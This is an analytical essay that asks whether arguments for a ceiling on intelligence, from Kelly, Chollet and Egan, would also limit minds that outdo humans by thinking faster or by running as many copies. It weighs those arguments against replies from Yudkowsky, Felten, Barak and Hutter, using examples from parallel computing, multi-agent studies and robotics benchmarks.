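# Do Arguments for a Ceiling on Intelligence Also Limit Fast and Numerous Minds?

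## Three ways to exceed a human mind, and what a ceiling would limit

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outdoes humans in virtually every field that matters to them. Some sceptics doubt that one can exist and offer a ceiling argument, which holds that intelligence cannot rise far, or at all, above the human level. Even if they are right, a machine no cleverer than a person might still outdo people by thinking faster or by running as a large number of copies.

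Suppose a computer could run a million copies of the mind of a good human scientist who is no genius, each thinking a hundred times faster than she does. No copy would get more out of an hour's worth of thought than she would, but together they would do a hundred million scientist-years of thinking every calendar year. If it were proved that no mind will ever be much cleverer than this scientist, how much of the computer's advantage would that remove?

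People who build AI systems expect something similar. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that clusters of the necessary size should exist by about 2027. Amodei's instances are geniuses, while the scientist's case keeps the numbers and speed but not the genius. At Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider millions or billions of human-level systems running orders of magnitude faster than people, and find it hard to deny that the whole would be a superintelligence even though no single member is. As a rough yardstick, they ask that a superintelligence outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. Thirty thousand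 such experts would put in 300,000 years of thought, which the million fast copies would match in about 26 hours. Most of the disagreement is about how years of thought turn into results.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster" (quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, 2018). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

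Bostrom's example of a fast mind is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a particular brain. In a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running ten thousand times faster than the original writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. That is about right, since four hours at that speed amount to four and a half years of unbroken thought. In the same passage, the emulation watches a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for hours. Everything around a sped-up mind appears to slow down by the same factor, so the emulation has more time to think about the same events.

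The collective form must outperform existing cognitive systems, including companies, universities and the scientific community, which already do things that no individual could. Adding a thousand researchers would not be enough. Quality is the hardest of the three forms to define, and Bostrom explains it by analogy with the gap between people and other animals, or between people who have a particular mental capacity and people who lack it.

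Each form suggests a route past human ability. A mind could do what a human mind does, only faster (speed). Many minds, each no better than a human one, could work together (collective). Or minds could think better than humans without being faster or more numerous (quality). Before the book, Bostrom (2009) separated these advantages in a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*. He listed processing speed (an artificial neuron could work a million times faster than a living one), easy copying (each copy starts with everything its predecessors knew), and better architectures and learning algorithms. He called the last group "qualitative" and thought it harder to predict, but possibly more important than speed or memory. A ceiling on quality would therefore remove what may be the largest advantage, but leave speed and copying.

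Bostrom also distinguishes between a system's direct and indirect reach. Direct reach covers the tasks the system can carry out as it is, and it differs among the three forms because each suits different tasks. Indirect reach also includes whatever the system could achieve by first building or inventing something else. A fast mind could spend its extra time designing a better mind, and a better mind could work out how to run faster or copy itself. Bostrom holds that the three forms have the same indirect reach because each could give rise to the others in this way, but a ceiling on quality would put that claim in doubt.

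### Why speed and numbers are not interchangeable

A million minds at normal speed and one mind at a million times normal speed do the same amount of thinking per year, but they cannot do the same things with it. An easy Sudoku puzzle has many blanks that can be filled independently, so several people can share the work. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so a second solver mostly waits for the first. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use this contrast in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* to distinguish "wide" problems from "deep" ones. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding processors speeds up only the stack.

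Amdahl's law, an old result about parallel computing, limits how much adding workers can speed up a job. If a tenth of the job has to be done in sequence, a million workers can finish it at most ten times as fast as one worker. If the job consists only of thinking, a single mind running a hundred times faster finishes it in a hundredth of the time, because the sequential part speeds up too.

It is less certain how often real problems are deep. Liu and colleagues argue that simulating physical systems, making sequential decisions and answering mathematical questions all belong in that class, but they assume, as most complexity theorists do, that some efficiently solvable problems can't be parallelized effectively. Their argument also concerns the worst case, and many instances that come up in practice may have a shortcut or an approximate answer that a team can reach together.

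A second drawback of large numbers is that workers have to communicate. Among *n* workers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs: 28 for a team of eight, 496 for a team of 32, and about 500 billion for a million copies. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of between one and 32 AI agents build web applications, and measured how much text the model processed per agent. That amount fell as the team grew to about eight agents and rose afterwards. We can infer little about the quality of the software from this measure of expense. A team also doesn't have to use every possible link, and a coordinator who passes on only what each member needs avoids most of them.

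*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that the nature of the task matters more than the size of the team. It compared lone AI agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, the best kind of team did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a "coordination tax". A lone agent can see the whole history of the work, while team members must condense what they know into messages and lose some of it. However, the study held total computation equal, so each team member had less computation than the lone agent. A million extra copies of a scientist would bring their own computers, so adding them should hurt performance less than dividing a fixed amount of computation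 among them.

All this favours speed, and *Superintelligence 5* concludes that anything a collective can do, a single mind with an equally large gain in speed can do at least as well. It also raises the objection that people in a group have different knowledge and approaches, which one mind lacks. But a fast mind could get variety by trying different approaches in turn.

Time that passes outside the mind is a better exception. If a cell culture takes a week to grow, it takes a week no matter who is waiting, so a hundred people with a hundred incubators learn more that week than one very fast person with a single incubator. Much of that advantage comes from the extra incubators, since the fast person could run all hundred if she had enough hands. Neither speed nor numbers can shorten a chain of slow experiments in which each must wait for the one before. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*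 (2024), uses the term serial dependence for cases where discovery B requires a tool or knowledge from discovery A. He guesses that many, perhaps most, of the great discoveries in biology do not depend on one another in this way, and that researchers could pursue them in parallel.

### Keeping accounts

A simple identity keeps the three routes apart:

*results per year = results per observation × observations per mind per year × effective number of minds*

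An observation is anything a mind learns from outside its own thinking, such as an instrument reading, the outcome of a trial or the output of a program. Results are whatever one wants to count, such as discoveries or working devices. The first factor is closely related to sample efficiency, which is how much a mind learns from a given amount of experience. The effective number is the number of independent minds that would achieve as much as the actual, similar ones. A million copies of one scientist share her training and blind spots, and many of them will have the same ideas, so their effective number may be far below a million. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how far near-identical AI systems can achieve the gains that human groups get from specialisation.

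The quality route works on the first factor, the speed route chiefly on the second and the collective route on the third. With invented but not absurd figures, the sums look like this:

| Case | Results per observation | Observations per mind per year | Effective number of minds | Results per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human scientist | 0.01 | 200 | 1 | 2 |
| One mind at a quality ceiling twice as high | 0.02 | 200 | 1 | 4 |
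| A million copies, 100 times faster, nothing to wait for | 0.01 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| The same copies, with slow laboratories | 0.01 | 400 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The second row assumes a low ceiling, as the sceptic claims, so the quality route yields only a doubling. The two rows below it assume that duplication and poor coordination waste 999 of every thousand copies. In the last row, laboratories are so slow that a hundredfold gain in speed only doubles the number of observations, but the copies still produce two thousand times as much as the original scientist.

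That figure is too simple, because the factors interact. In the last row, each copy does a hundred times as much thinking per year but sees only twice as many observations, so it can give each observation fifty times as much thought. It can look for patterns that she would have missed, or choose the next experiment with more care. The laboratory limits how much extra speed can raise the second factor, but the speed may make up part of that loss by raising the first.

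The need to interact with the world can also limit what more copies add. Suppose that a particle accelerator makes 500 runs a year. A thousand physicists would get half a run each, and a million would get one run per two thousand physicists. The extra physicists could add only more thought about the same 500 runs. Amodei describes such cases using an idea from economics, the marginal return to intelligence. He compares them to an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little by hiring more pilots. The last two rows of the table hold only if every mind has the equipment it needs.

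### A ceiling per what?

Each factor in the identity is a rate or a count. A ceiling argument, when spelled out, limits a rate, so one has to check what that rate is measured per. For example, a limit on learning per observation does not by itself limit discoveries per year.

The clearest limit on how much a mind can learn from each observation comes from theory. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, an ideal agent that can be defined mathematically but that no computer can run. No method of prediction can make fewer mistakes than AIXI's on average over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more. But the theorem doesn't limit how fast a mind can run. If two minds both came close to the limit, they would learn the same amount from each observation, but in a field where observations come quickly, one that ran a hundred times faster would be far ahead by the end of the year.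 The AI researcher François Chollet describes a similar limit when he calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an optimal value, a view that Towell disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*.

A limit on how much any mind can learn from an observation, however long it thinks, would also cap what a fast mind gains by thinking fifty times longer about each experiment. It would not cap that gain if it covered only what a mind can learn from an observation in an hour of thought. Where observations are scarce, this difference could decide whether speed helps much.

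Other limits apply to different units, such as a game, a brain or a year. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that perfect play sets an upper bound on intelligence in a world made only of chess, even if thinking there became explosively fast. That bound applies to each game, so a perfect player could still play a thousand games at once. Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), offers Dunbar's number as a model of the limits that intelligence might run into: people seem able to maintain only some 100 to 250 stable relationships. That limit applies to each brain, and people have long built organisations with far more than 250 members. The slow cell culture limits the number of successive experiments per year, however good the mind running them. Walsh adds that nothing shows human intelligence to be either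 near a limit or far below one. An argument can be right about how high a ceiling is and still leave unclear what it limits.

The ceiling arguments fall into three families. The writer Kevin Kelly and Chollet have both made the argument from the environment, which is that a mind's achievements depend on experiments, tools and accumulated culture, so extra intellect soon has nothing more to work on. The argument from embodiment is that intelligence grows out of a particular body, its senses and its upbringing, so nobody can simply increase it in a machine that has none of these. The third family is based on the no-free-lunch theorems, which prove that all methods of search or learning perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Proponents conclude that there is no such thing as general intelligence, so a machine cannot have more of it.

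## The case that the world limits every kind of mind

Thinkism is Kelly's name for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back. He first attacked it in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, which criticized people who expected a "Singularity", a burst of progress that would start when a machine smarter than people designed one smarter still. In a scenario he quotes from them, the first such machine absorbs all the spare computing power on the internet within hours, and a few hours later it can design artificial proteins. It sends orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier brings proteins that, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny device for building better devices. Kelly supposes that a smarter-than-human machine appears on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and answers that "not much" happens the next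 day.

Even in the enthusiasts' scenario, the machine spends most of its time waiting for deliveries by post. Kelly thinks real research involves far more waiting than that, and he accuses the enthusiasts of confusing intelligence with work. Nobody can find out how a cell ages by reading everything about cells and thinking hard, because the literature doesn't contain the answer. Finding out requires experiments, and many take days, months or years because they depend on the speed of a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

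This argument does not require a ceiling on intelligence. In the same post, Kelly sees nothing in the universe that would prevent a machine as smart as a person, and probably nothing to prevent a smarter one. He argues that only so many experimental results can arrive in a year, and that limit holds back a fast mind most. A mind running a thousand times faster than a person would experience 19 years while a cell culture grew for a week. Kelly does not compare the three kinds of mind, and his collider example does not show how they differ, because with no collider at all, it would not matter whether the physicists were a thousand times smarter, faster or more numerous.

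Kelly also concedes more than his tone suggests. In 2008 he wrote that AI would "hopefully" speed up discovery significantly. In a longer 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he wrote that it would "certainly" do so, partly because a machine unlike us will ask questions that no human would. He denies only that discoveries will be instant, and adds that simulations can't make them instant because people must still check the simulations against reality. Both essays are consistent with AI making biology ten times faster, which would leave unaided human biologists far behind.

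### Many abilities, all of them finite

In the 2017 essay, Kelly also argues that no single scale can measure intelligence, because it consists of many abilities that different species combine in different ways. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is poor at much else. Kelly therefore thinks "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He adds that each ability must have a limit, since scientists know of no infinite physical quantity, and he questions why we assume that the limit is far above us, asking, "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

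Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that superintelligence could exist even if all of this were true. A machine only has to be better than us, not unlimited or humanlike. He also rejects the idea that intelligence having many dimensions makes comparison meaningless. A centre fielder in baseball has to run, throw, hit and judge pitches, yet every centre fielder in the major leagues is a vastly better player than Felten because each of them beats him at all of these skills.

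One of Felten's readers objected that we know which skills a centre fielder needs but have no comparable list for intelligence. The objection is fair against anyone who claims to have built a better kind of mind, but it matters much less for speed and numbers. A copy of the scientist that runs a hundred times faster than she does has the same abilities, so we can tell that the copy is ahead without listing them.

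Kelly expects machines to exceed us in many dimensions, but he doesn't expect any one machine to do everything better, because he believes every design involves trade-offs. He compares artificial minds to the machines of the industrial age. No single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, but he says that machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut anyone. A varied enough collection of artificial minds could outdo people in the same way, so his analogy supports the collective route.

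There is a limit, as Kelly says, but a finite limit can still be far above the human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the mistake of thinking otherwise "bounded, therefore harmless" in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He points out that a supernova isn't infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit won't save you from one. The limit on speed leaves a great deal of room. Signals in the fastest human nerves travel at about 100 metres per second, and light travels about three million times faster.

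It is harder to tell whether people are near the maximum in quality. Kelly's own examples suggest that they are not in some dimensions, since he calls the calculator a genius at maths and grants that Google's memory exceeds ours. Recent mathematics also suggests that they are not, though less clearly than it might seem. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which the best mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. Three years earlier, the company had rated its models as good at grade-school maths. The models have clearly gone beyond what human mathematicians had achieved, but we can't tell how from the result alone. They may have had better ideas than any mathematician, or they may have worked through a larger number of ordinary ideas in 88 hours than the whole profession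 had in decades. In the second case, a ceiling on quality would not have stopped them.

Kelly accepts that he could be wrong and puts the chance of a singularity above zero. He still seemed unconvinced in September 2026, when Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, introduced him as someone who refuses to believe in either heaven or hell.

### Minds and their bodies

*The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet's 2017 essay, argues against a runaway process in which an AI slightly better than people designs a better AI, which designs a better one again, until people are far behind. A machine could surpass people without this process, so we need to examine each of Chollet's premises separately to see what else it would rule out.

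Chollet begins by claiming that intelligence is situational. A brain works only as part of a system that includes a body, an upbringing and an environment, and it specialises in the problems of its own way of life. He also cites a no-free-lunch theorem in support. He imagines a newly made human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. The brain comes prepared for hands that grab and eyes in a head that turns, so he doubts it would learn to use eight arms or even survive more than a few days. He adds that children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence. He concludes that adjusting an agent's brain alone can't make it arbitrarily smarter, any more than speeding up the conveyor belt can raise a factory's output.

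This argument is mainly about quality, since it denies that a better brain is enough. The conveyor belt, however, is an image of speed. It fits a mind that has to work through a human body at the body's pace, but not a mind whose surroundings are also software, because those surroundings can speed up along with it. The argument puts almost no limit on numbers. It may take a body and a childhood to produce one good scientist, but every copy of her mind already has what she gained from both, so the copies don't need childhoods of their own.

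Kelly's version of the argument bears more directly on speed. He says that any computer can in principle carry out any computation, but only with unlimited time and memory. In practice, he thinks, the material matters, and only something very like living brain tissue will produce very humanlike thought. If he is right, there may never be an emulation of the scientist that runs a hundred times faster than she does, because it would have to be made of something like brain tissue and would run at about the speed of a brain. But a machine that thinks differently might still do the same work sooner. Kelly expects machines to think differently and regards this as their main strength.

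Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience of its situation, but says nobody has shown that it needs a lot. He argues that it wouldn't matter if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body. The part of the human brain that controls movement may be too specialised for eight arms, but people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot by thinking about it, as they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

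His example for upbringing is the board game Go. Human players learn from masters and a vast record of past games, and not even the most talented person could reinvent all that alone and then beat a professional. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo also started from human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and learned by playing against itself. It was far above the human level after three days.

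Go is an easy case, though, because a computer can simulate the whole game quickly and exactly. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in those three days, and a person who played ten a day would need 274 years to play one million. The program needed much more experience than a human master does but got it much sooner, so its success is stronger evidence for the value of speed than for the value of quality. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a general AI could not overtake human science in the same way, but most of science has no fast, exact simulation of its subject for an AI to practise on.

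By late 2026 there was a more direct test of the octopus example, because general language models had begun to control robots. These models learn mostly from text and images and have never had a body. In November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera on its head (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, 2026). Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, then had to perform them in scenes with new layouts and lighting.

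The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for finding their way through a warehouse, and Astra also mastered a toy piano and an abacus. But none got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. They could get a box onto a shelf only by pressing it between the robot's palms, without closing the fingers.

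These models resemble Yudkowsky's people at a console more than Chollet's brain in an octopus. After five practice runs, a model with no body of its own could make some use of an unfamiliar one, as long as other software kept it balanced. Researchers at Anthropic had found much the same in July. Models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints themselves, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller.

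A harsher test, Robots' Last Exam, required models to complete whole jobs. *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn*, a Vietnamese news report from Báo Mới, says that none of nine models finished any of the 16 jobs in a simulated robot body, though the best model finished five when it could move a set of grippers around freely. The model was the same in both setups, so the difference came from the body, and to that extent Chollet is right that a good brain is not enough.

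In the humanoid test, the robot spent only a small fraction of each session moving. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* likewise describes how GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had to pause for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, which made it too slow for most robotics tasks. The delay came from thinking rather than from the body, the reverse of what Kelly describes, so faster thinking would help immediately. A better connection between mind and body would help too. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Robocurve gave Astra tools for sending several commands without stopping to think after each one. Laurente-Ticong reports that the arms then stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five of ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

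### The environment as the bottleneck

Chollet also argues, more broadly, that our surroundings, not our brains, currently limit our intelligence. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few problems that stretched her. Most people's surroundings are richer today, but Chollet sees no sign that they offer more than our brains can already use. In a later interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, he gives the example of Einstein, a genius who met a big problem at the right time and might otherwise have remained a patent clerk. When one part of such a system improves, he says, another becomes the bottleneck.

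If this is right, it limits all three routes, because a better brain, a faster brain and a million extra brains would all improve something that isn't limiting progress. The Einstein example, however, weakens Chollet's case for a limit on numerous minds. If discovery depends on a lucky match between a mind and a problem, then a million copies of a good scientist, each working on a different problem, would produce many more such matches.

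The Manhattan Project is better evidence for the premise. It brought some of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos, but as The Korea Times notes, the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. Plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Robert Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, but that scientists alone could not have built it. Physicists who thought a thousand times faster would still have had to wait for the plants. Cost is an imperfect measure of that wait, since a cheap step can take a long time, and designing the plants also took thought.

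The same article argues that AI does best where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, and worse where results come slowly, as in cancer research. This claim is more careful than Chollet's because it allows the bottleneck to vary by field. A mathematician needs very little from the environment, so a fast mathematical mind can work with little waiting.

Chollet applies his premise even to AI research, where he says our brains "were never a significant bottleneck". Yudkowsky finds this startling. He imagines AI researchers in a virtual world who think a thousand times faster than they do now but can do no new experiments in physics or biology. They still have computers, which would seem very slow to them. He suggests that progress might go 50 times faster. He thinks that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed up progress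 by a factor of five at most. These numbers are guesses, but a 50-fold speedup would fit a century of AI research into two years, even with 95% of the extra thinking speed wasted.

He also asks whether Chollet's premise implies that technology will be no more advanced in a hundred years than it is today. Presumably it doesn't. Perhaps new opportunities appear only as people use up the old ones, but then a faster mind might use them up sooner. Chollet seems to allow for this. In the interview he says that one "can absolutely accelerate any problem solving process", and that he is questioning a popular story rather than trying to prove anything.

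### What people with very high IQs achieve

Chollet argues that people with extraordinary IQs don't take over the world or solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable, as they would if intelligence alone determined what people achieve. He infers that an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body, in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does now.

This evidence concerns only the quality of intelligence. No one with a high IQ has thought ten thousand times faster than her neighbours or existed in a million copies, so we can't learn from such people's careers what greater speed or numbers would do.

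Even as evidence about quality, the comparison between people has a weakness. Yudkowsky first repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's retort, which was to name von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. His main objection is that people are too alike for the comparison to be informative. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genetic components, each present in half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the components for the sake of the ability. Complex mental machinery must therefore be common to nearly everyone, and a genius has the same kind of brain as the rest of us with small adjustments. Inferring a ceiling from the best human minds means judging all possible minds by a tiny sample of nearly identical ones. The same reasoning, applied to the best human Go players, would have set a ceiling on Go skill that AlphaGo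 Zero exceeded.

Yudkowsky tests any argument against superhuman intelligence by asking why it doesn't also rule out people being much more capable than chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no human could walk on the Moon. Several of Chollet's premises fail this test when he uses them to set a ceiling near the human level, because chimpanzees also have bodies, specialised brains and an environment that limits them.

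The test is less useful for working out which route people took. Chollet could answer that they reached the Moon through civilisation, since he regards a smart human raised in the jungle as just a hairless ape. One of Yudkowsky's own examples fits that answer fairly well. He says a person from 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how temperature depends on pressure. Human brains hardly changed between 1517 and 2017, but a great many people did five centuries of further work. Fast or numerous minds might do as much in less time. Individual brains must matter too, though, since chimpanzees raised among people don't become engineers.

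### Civilisation and the pace of science

Chollet agrees that civilisation makes the difference. He says no individual could design a mind better than a human one, but billions of brains working over thousands of years, with books, mathematics and computers, may eventually manage it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview he calls science superhuman because it handles problems on a scale that no one person can. This premise counts against higher quality in a single mind, but it allows that a collective can do what an individual can't. A million copies of a scientist, with a shared library and a division of labour, would have much of what he thinks makes civilisation clever.

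He expects AIs to contribute to our civilisation rather than outpace it. That may happen, but we can't infer from the premise how much of the work AIs could come to do. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic says its model Claude already writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge.

In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted part of Chollet's case, including the point that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people change history. But he thought the achievements of ordinary people counted against Chollet's conclusion. He argued that because ordinary people have made significant progress over 200,000 years, a simulated population of average people, larger and faster than ours, would speed up scientific discovery. He doubted that progress would come from simulating people, and expected it to come from better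 tools and understanding.

Oddly, Yudkowsky expects less of crowds than Chollet does. He cites a chess match in which the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. He attributes the result to human speech, which he says carries too little information to join many brains into one. But a single game is weak evidence, and chess is hard to divide among many people because each move depends on the ones before it.

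Chollet's last premise concerns the number of minds. He maintains that science progresses linearly even though it consumes exponentially more resources. He says physics advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. In the interview, he cites work by the scientist Michael Nielsen in which experts rated later discoveries as no more significant than earlier ones. He attributes the pattern to several causes: the easy discoveries go first, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, larger communities put more effort into communication, and the remaining experiments need more expensive equipment.

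Suppose he is right, and say the world has ten million researchers, whose number has doubled every 15 years while progress has kept a steady pace. Each doubling of the total research ever done then produces 15 years' worth of progress at the ordinary pace. The scientist's million copies do a hundred million scientist-years of work per year, ten times as much as all the humans. In their first year, the total grows by about half, which yields roughly nine ordinary years of progress. The second year yields about six. If nobody adds more copies or human researchers, the pace is back to normal after some 20 years, by which time the world has made about 52 years' worth of progress.

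So even on Chollet's premise, adding many copies would bring a large gain, though the gain would fade unless the number of copies kept growing. The calculation rests on favorable assumptions: that the copies' work is as varied as human researchers' work and that they have all the equipment they need.

Boaz Barak disputes the premise. He thinks science has been accelerating because it keeps producing tools that help scientists. Chollet would reply that the usual signs of acceleration, such as counts of papers and patents, measure effort rather than results. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracies, which he thinks would not hold back a unified agent. He also points out that every new human has to learn everything from scratch, whereas a machine could copy knowledge.

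Yudkowsky objects more strongly when Chollet generalises from science to all complex systems and says that none can sustain exponential growth. He answers that world GDP has done so. This is a good reply to the general claim, but GDP measures production, which can grow exponentially while important discoveries arrive at a steady rate.

Chollet also says in the interview that he suspects science keeps a linear pace partly because scientists expect one. If they invest less and progress slows, easier discoveries become available and somebody steps in to make them. This weakens his premise as a limit on numerous minds, because the steady pace would then depend partly on how people choose to invest, and it's hard to say what would happen to it if a million new scientists arrived at once.

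### How much room the critics see

Yudkowsky and Felten think that the sceptics have argued badly, and they also believe that no ceiling is near. Felten is almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours, quite possibly within our lifetimes, and he expects it to happen gradually, in one dimension after another. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has a brain a hundred times the size of von Neumann's, has every human talent at its maximum or beyond, and runs at a million times our speed. He sees nothing in von Neumann's career to suggest that such a mind would achieve little. He doesn't much care whether an AI counts as one agent or a hundred, as long as the whole pursues its goals coherently. The limits he accepts are physical, such as the speed of light and the supply of atoms.

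Yudkowsky's positive evidence about the quality of minds comes from evolution. Brains grew larger over the last few million years of human ancestry, and he infers that extra brain brought increasing returns during that time. If so, our ancestors had not reached a ceiling, but the trend ends with us and can't show how much further it would have gone. The chimpanzee test has a similar gap, because a large step up to human intelligence doesn't guarantee another one above it. The case for room above us is stronger for speed, because we can see that the limit set by physics is far away. Someone could therefore agree with Chollet about how good a mind can get and with Yudkowsky about how fast it can run.

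## The case that only the quality of thought is capped

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan, a former programmer with a mathematics degree, holds something close to that combination. He said in *Piffle interview* (Farr, 1997) that most of human civilisation in his next novel would live inside computers as conscious software. Yet he doubts that any mind, however advanced, could understand things that people could never grasp.

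Egan explained why to the philosopher Russell Blackford in 2008, and Blackford put the passage on his blog as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Egan starts from Turing completeness, the fact that any computer able to perform a small set of basic operations can be programmed to do any calculation that another computer can do. His 1988 Amiga could do whatever his 2008 iMac could, if he was willing to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that something similar is true of minds. Other beings may think faster or have more facts at hand, but everyone who has mastered abstract reasoning uses the same general-purpose tools, which puts people on an equal footing with them. A billion-year-old alien civilisation would know a great deal that we don't, but he believes we could still understand it with enough patience "and a very large notebook".

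Egan's one exception is that the Amiga could not respond to external events in real time. He mentions it only in passing, but it covers much of the advantage of thinking faster. A program that needs an hour to work out how to land an aircraft is no use if the aircraft has a minute's fuel left. External events also include what other minds do, so the exception extends to markets, wars and races for a patent. People's patience is also limited. If an alien a million times faster than us spent one day on a chain of reasoning, a person following it step by step, without sleeping, would need more than 2,700 years.

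Universality is a theorem about computers, and Egan extends it to minds only by analogy. One of Blackford's readers objected that the analogy would put earthworms on our level, since they also have neurons and sensors. Egan can reply that earthworms have never mastered abstract reasoning, which is where he places the threshold. He would then need a reason to think there is no higher threshold.

Another reader compared two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka, that ran on the same hardware. Rybka was stronger by about 400 Elo points, a gap at which the better player scores roughly ten of every eleven points. A universal machine can evidently run a good program or a mediocre one. The same reader noted that Einstein could explain his ideas to other people, few of whom would have thought of them unaided. Egan's argument is about what a mind can understand given an explanation and unlimited time.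 Even if he is right, one mind might take an hour to find an idea that another would need a century to find from the same evidence. So his argument sets only a weak limit on quality, and none on speed or numbers.

### The reply from speed and copying

Egan dismisses forecasts in which an AI keeps rewriting itself until it is practically omnipotent. In the full interview with Blackford, he grants that this breaks no obvious law of physics or logic, but says that people who think it overwhelmingly likely "are waving their hands at close to the speed of light". He does assume that software minds could be copied. If people ever become software, he says, they will make backups of themselves.

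Readers of the forum LessWrong discussed Egan's views in *What To Do*, a thread about a 2011 blog post by the mathematician John Baez. One commenter said a recurring theme in Egan's fiction is that all minds face the same basic computing bottlenecks, so none is by nature vastly more capable than another. Another replied that even extreme confidence in this idea would not rule out an explosion of AI capabilities, because AIs could still be millions of times faster than people. The commenter added that AIs could multiply rapidly, since copying would save much of the training time, and could coordinate better than any human group. They could also raise their average ability in every field to the highest level any existing animal or machine has reached.

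The last item on that list concerns the quality of thought, but it doesn't require a machine to surpass the best human in any field. A machine that proved theorems as well as the best mathematician and diagnosed illness as well as the best doctor would have a breadth that no person has. The other items require no improvement in the quality of thought. Another commenter agreed, and found Egan's position strange because in some of his own stories a large difference in speed is enough to put one civilisation beyond another's reach.

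The historical evidence for this reply is that growth rates changed enormously in the Industrial Revolution, although people had the same brains as before. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began, and every 15 years in the industrial era. People in 1900 thought no faster than people in 1700, but there were more of them and they had better tools and institutions, so this history supports the collective route more than the speed route.

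### Who would notice a faster mind

Hutter distinguishes speed from quality more carefully than Egan or his critics do. By a speed explosion he means a rapid increase in computing resources, and by an intelligence explosion a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level. He repeats Yudkowsky's argument that speed could explode even if nobody became more intelligent. If researchers double the speed of computers every two years, then once the researchers are themselves software, they double it every two years of their own subjective time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the two after that take six months and three months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years.

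Hutter expects physical limits to stop the series eventually, although he thinks today's computers are very far from them. The argument also assumes that the factories speed up along with the designers, which Kelly would not accept.

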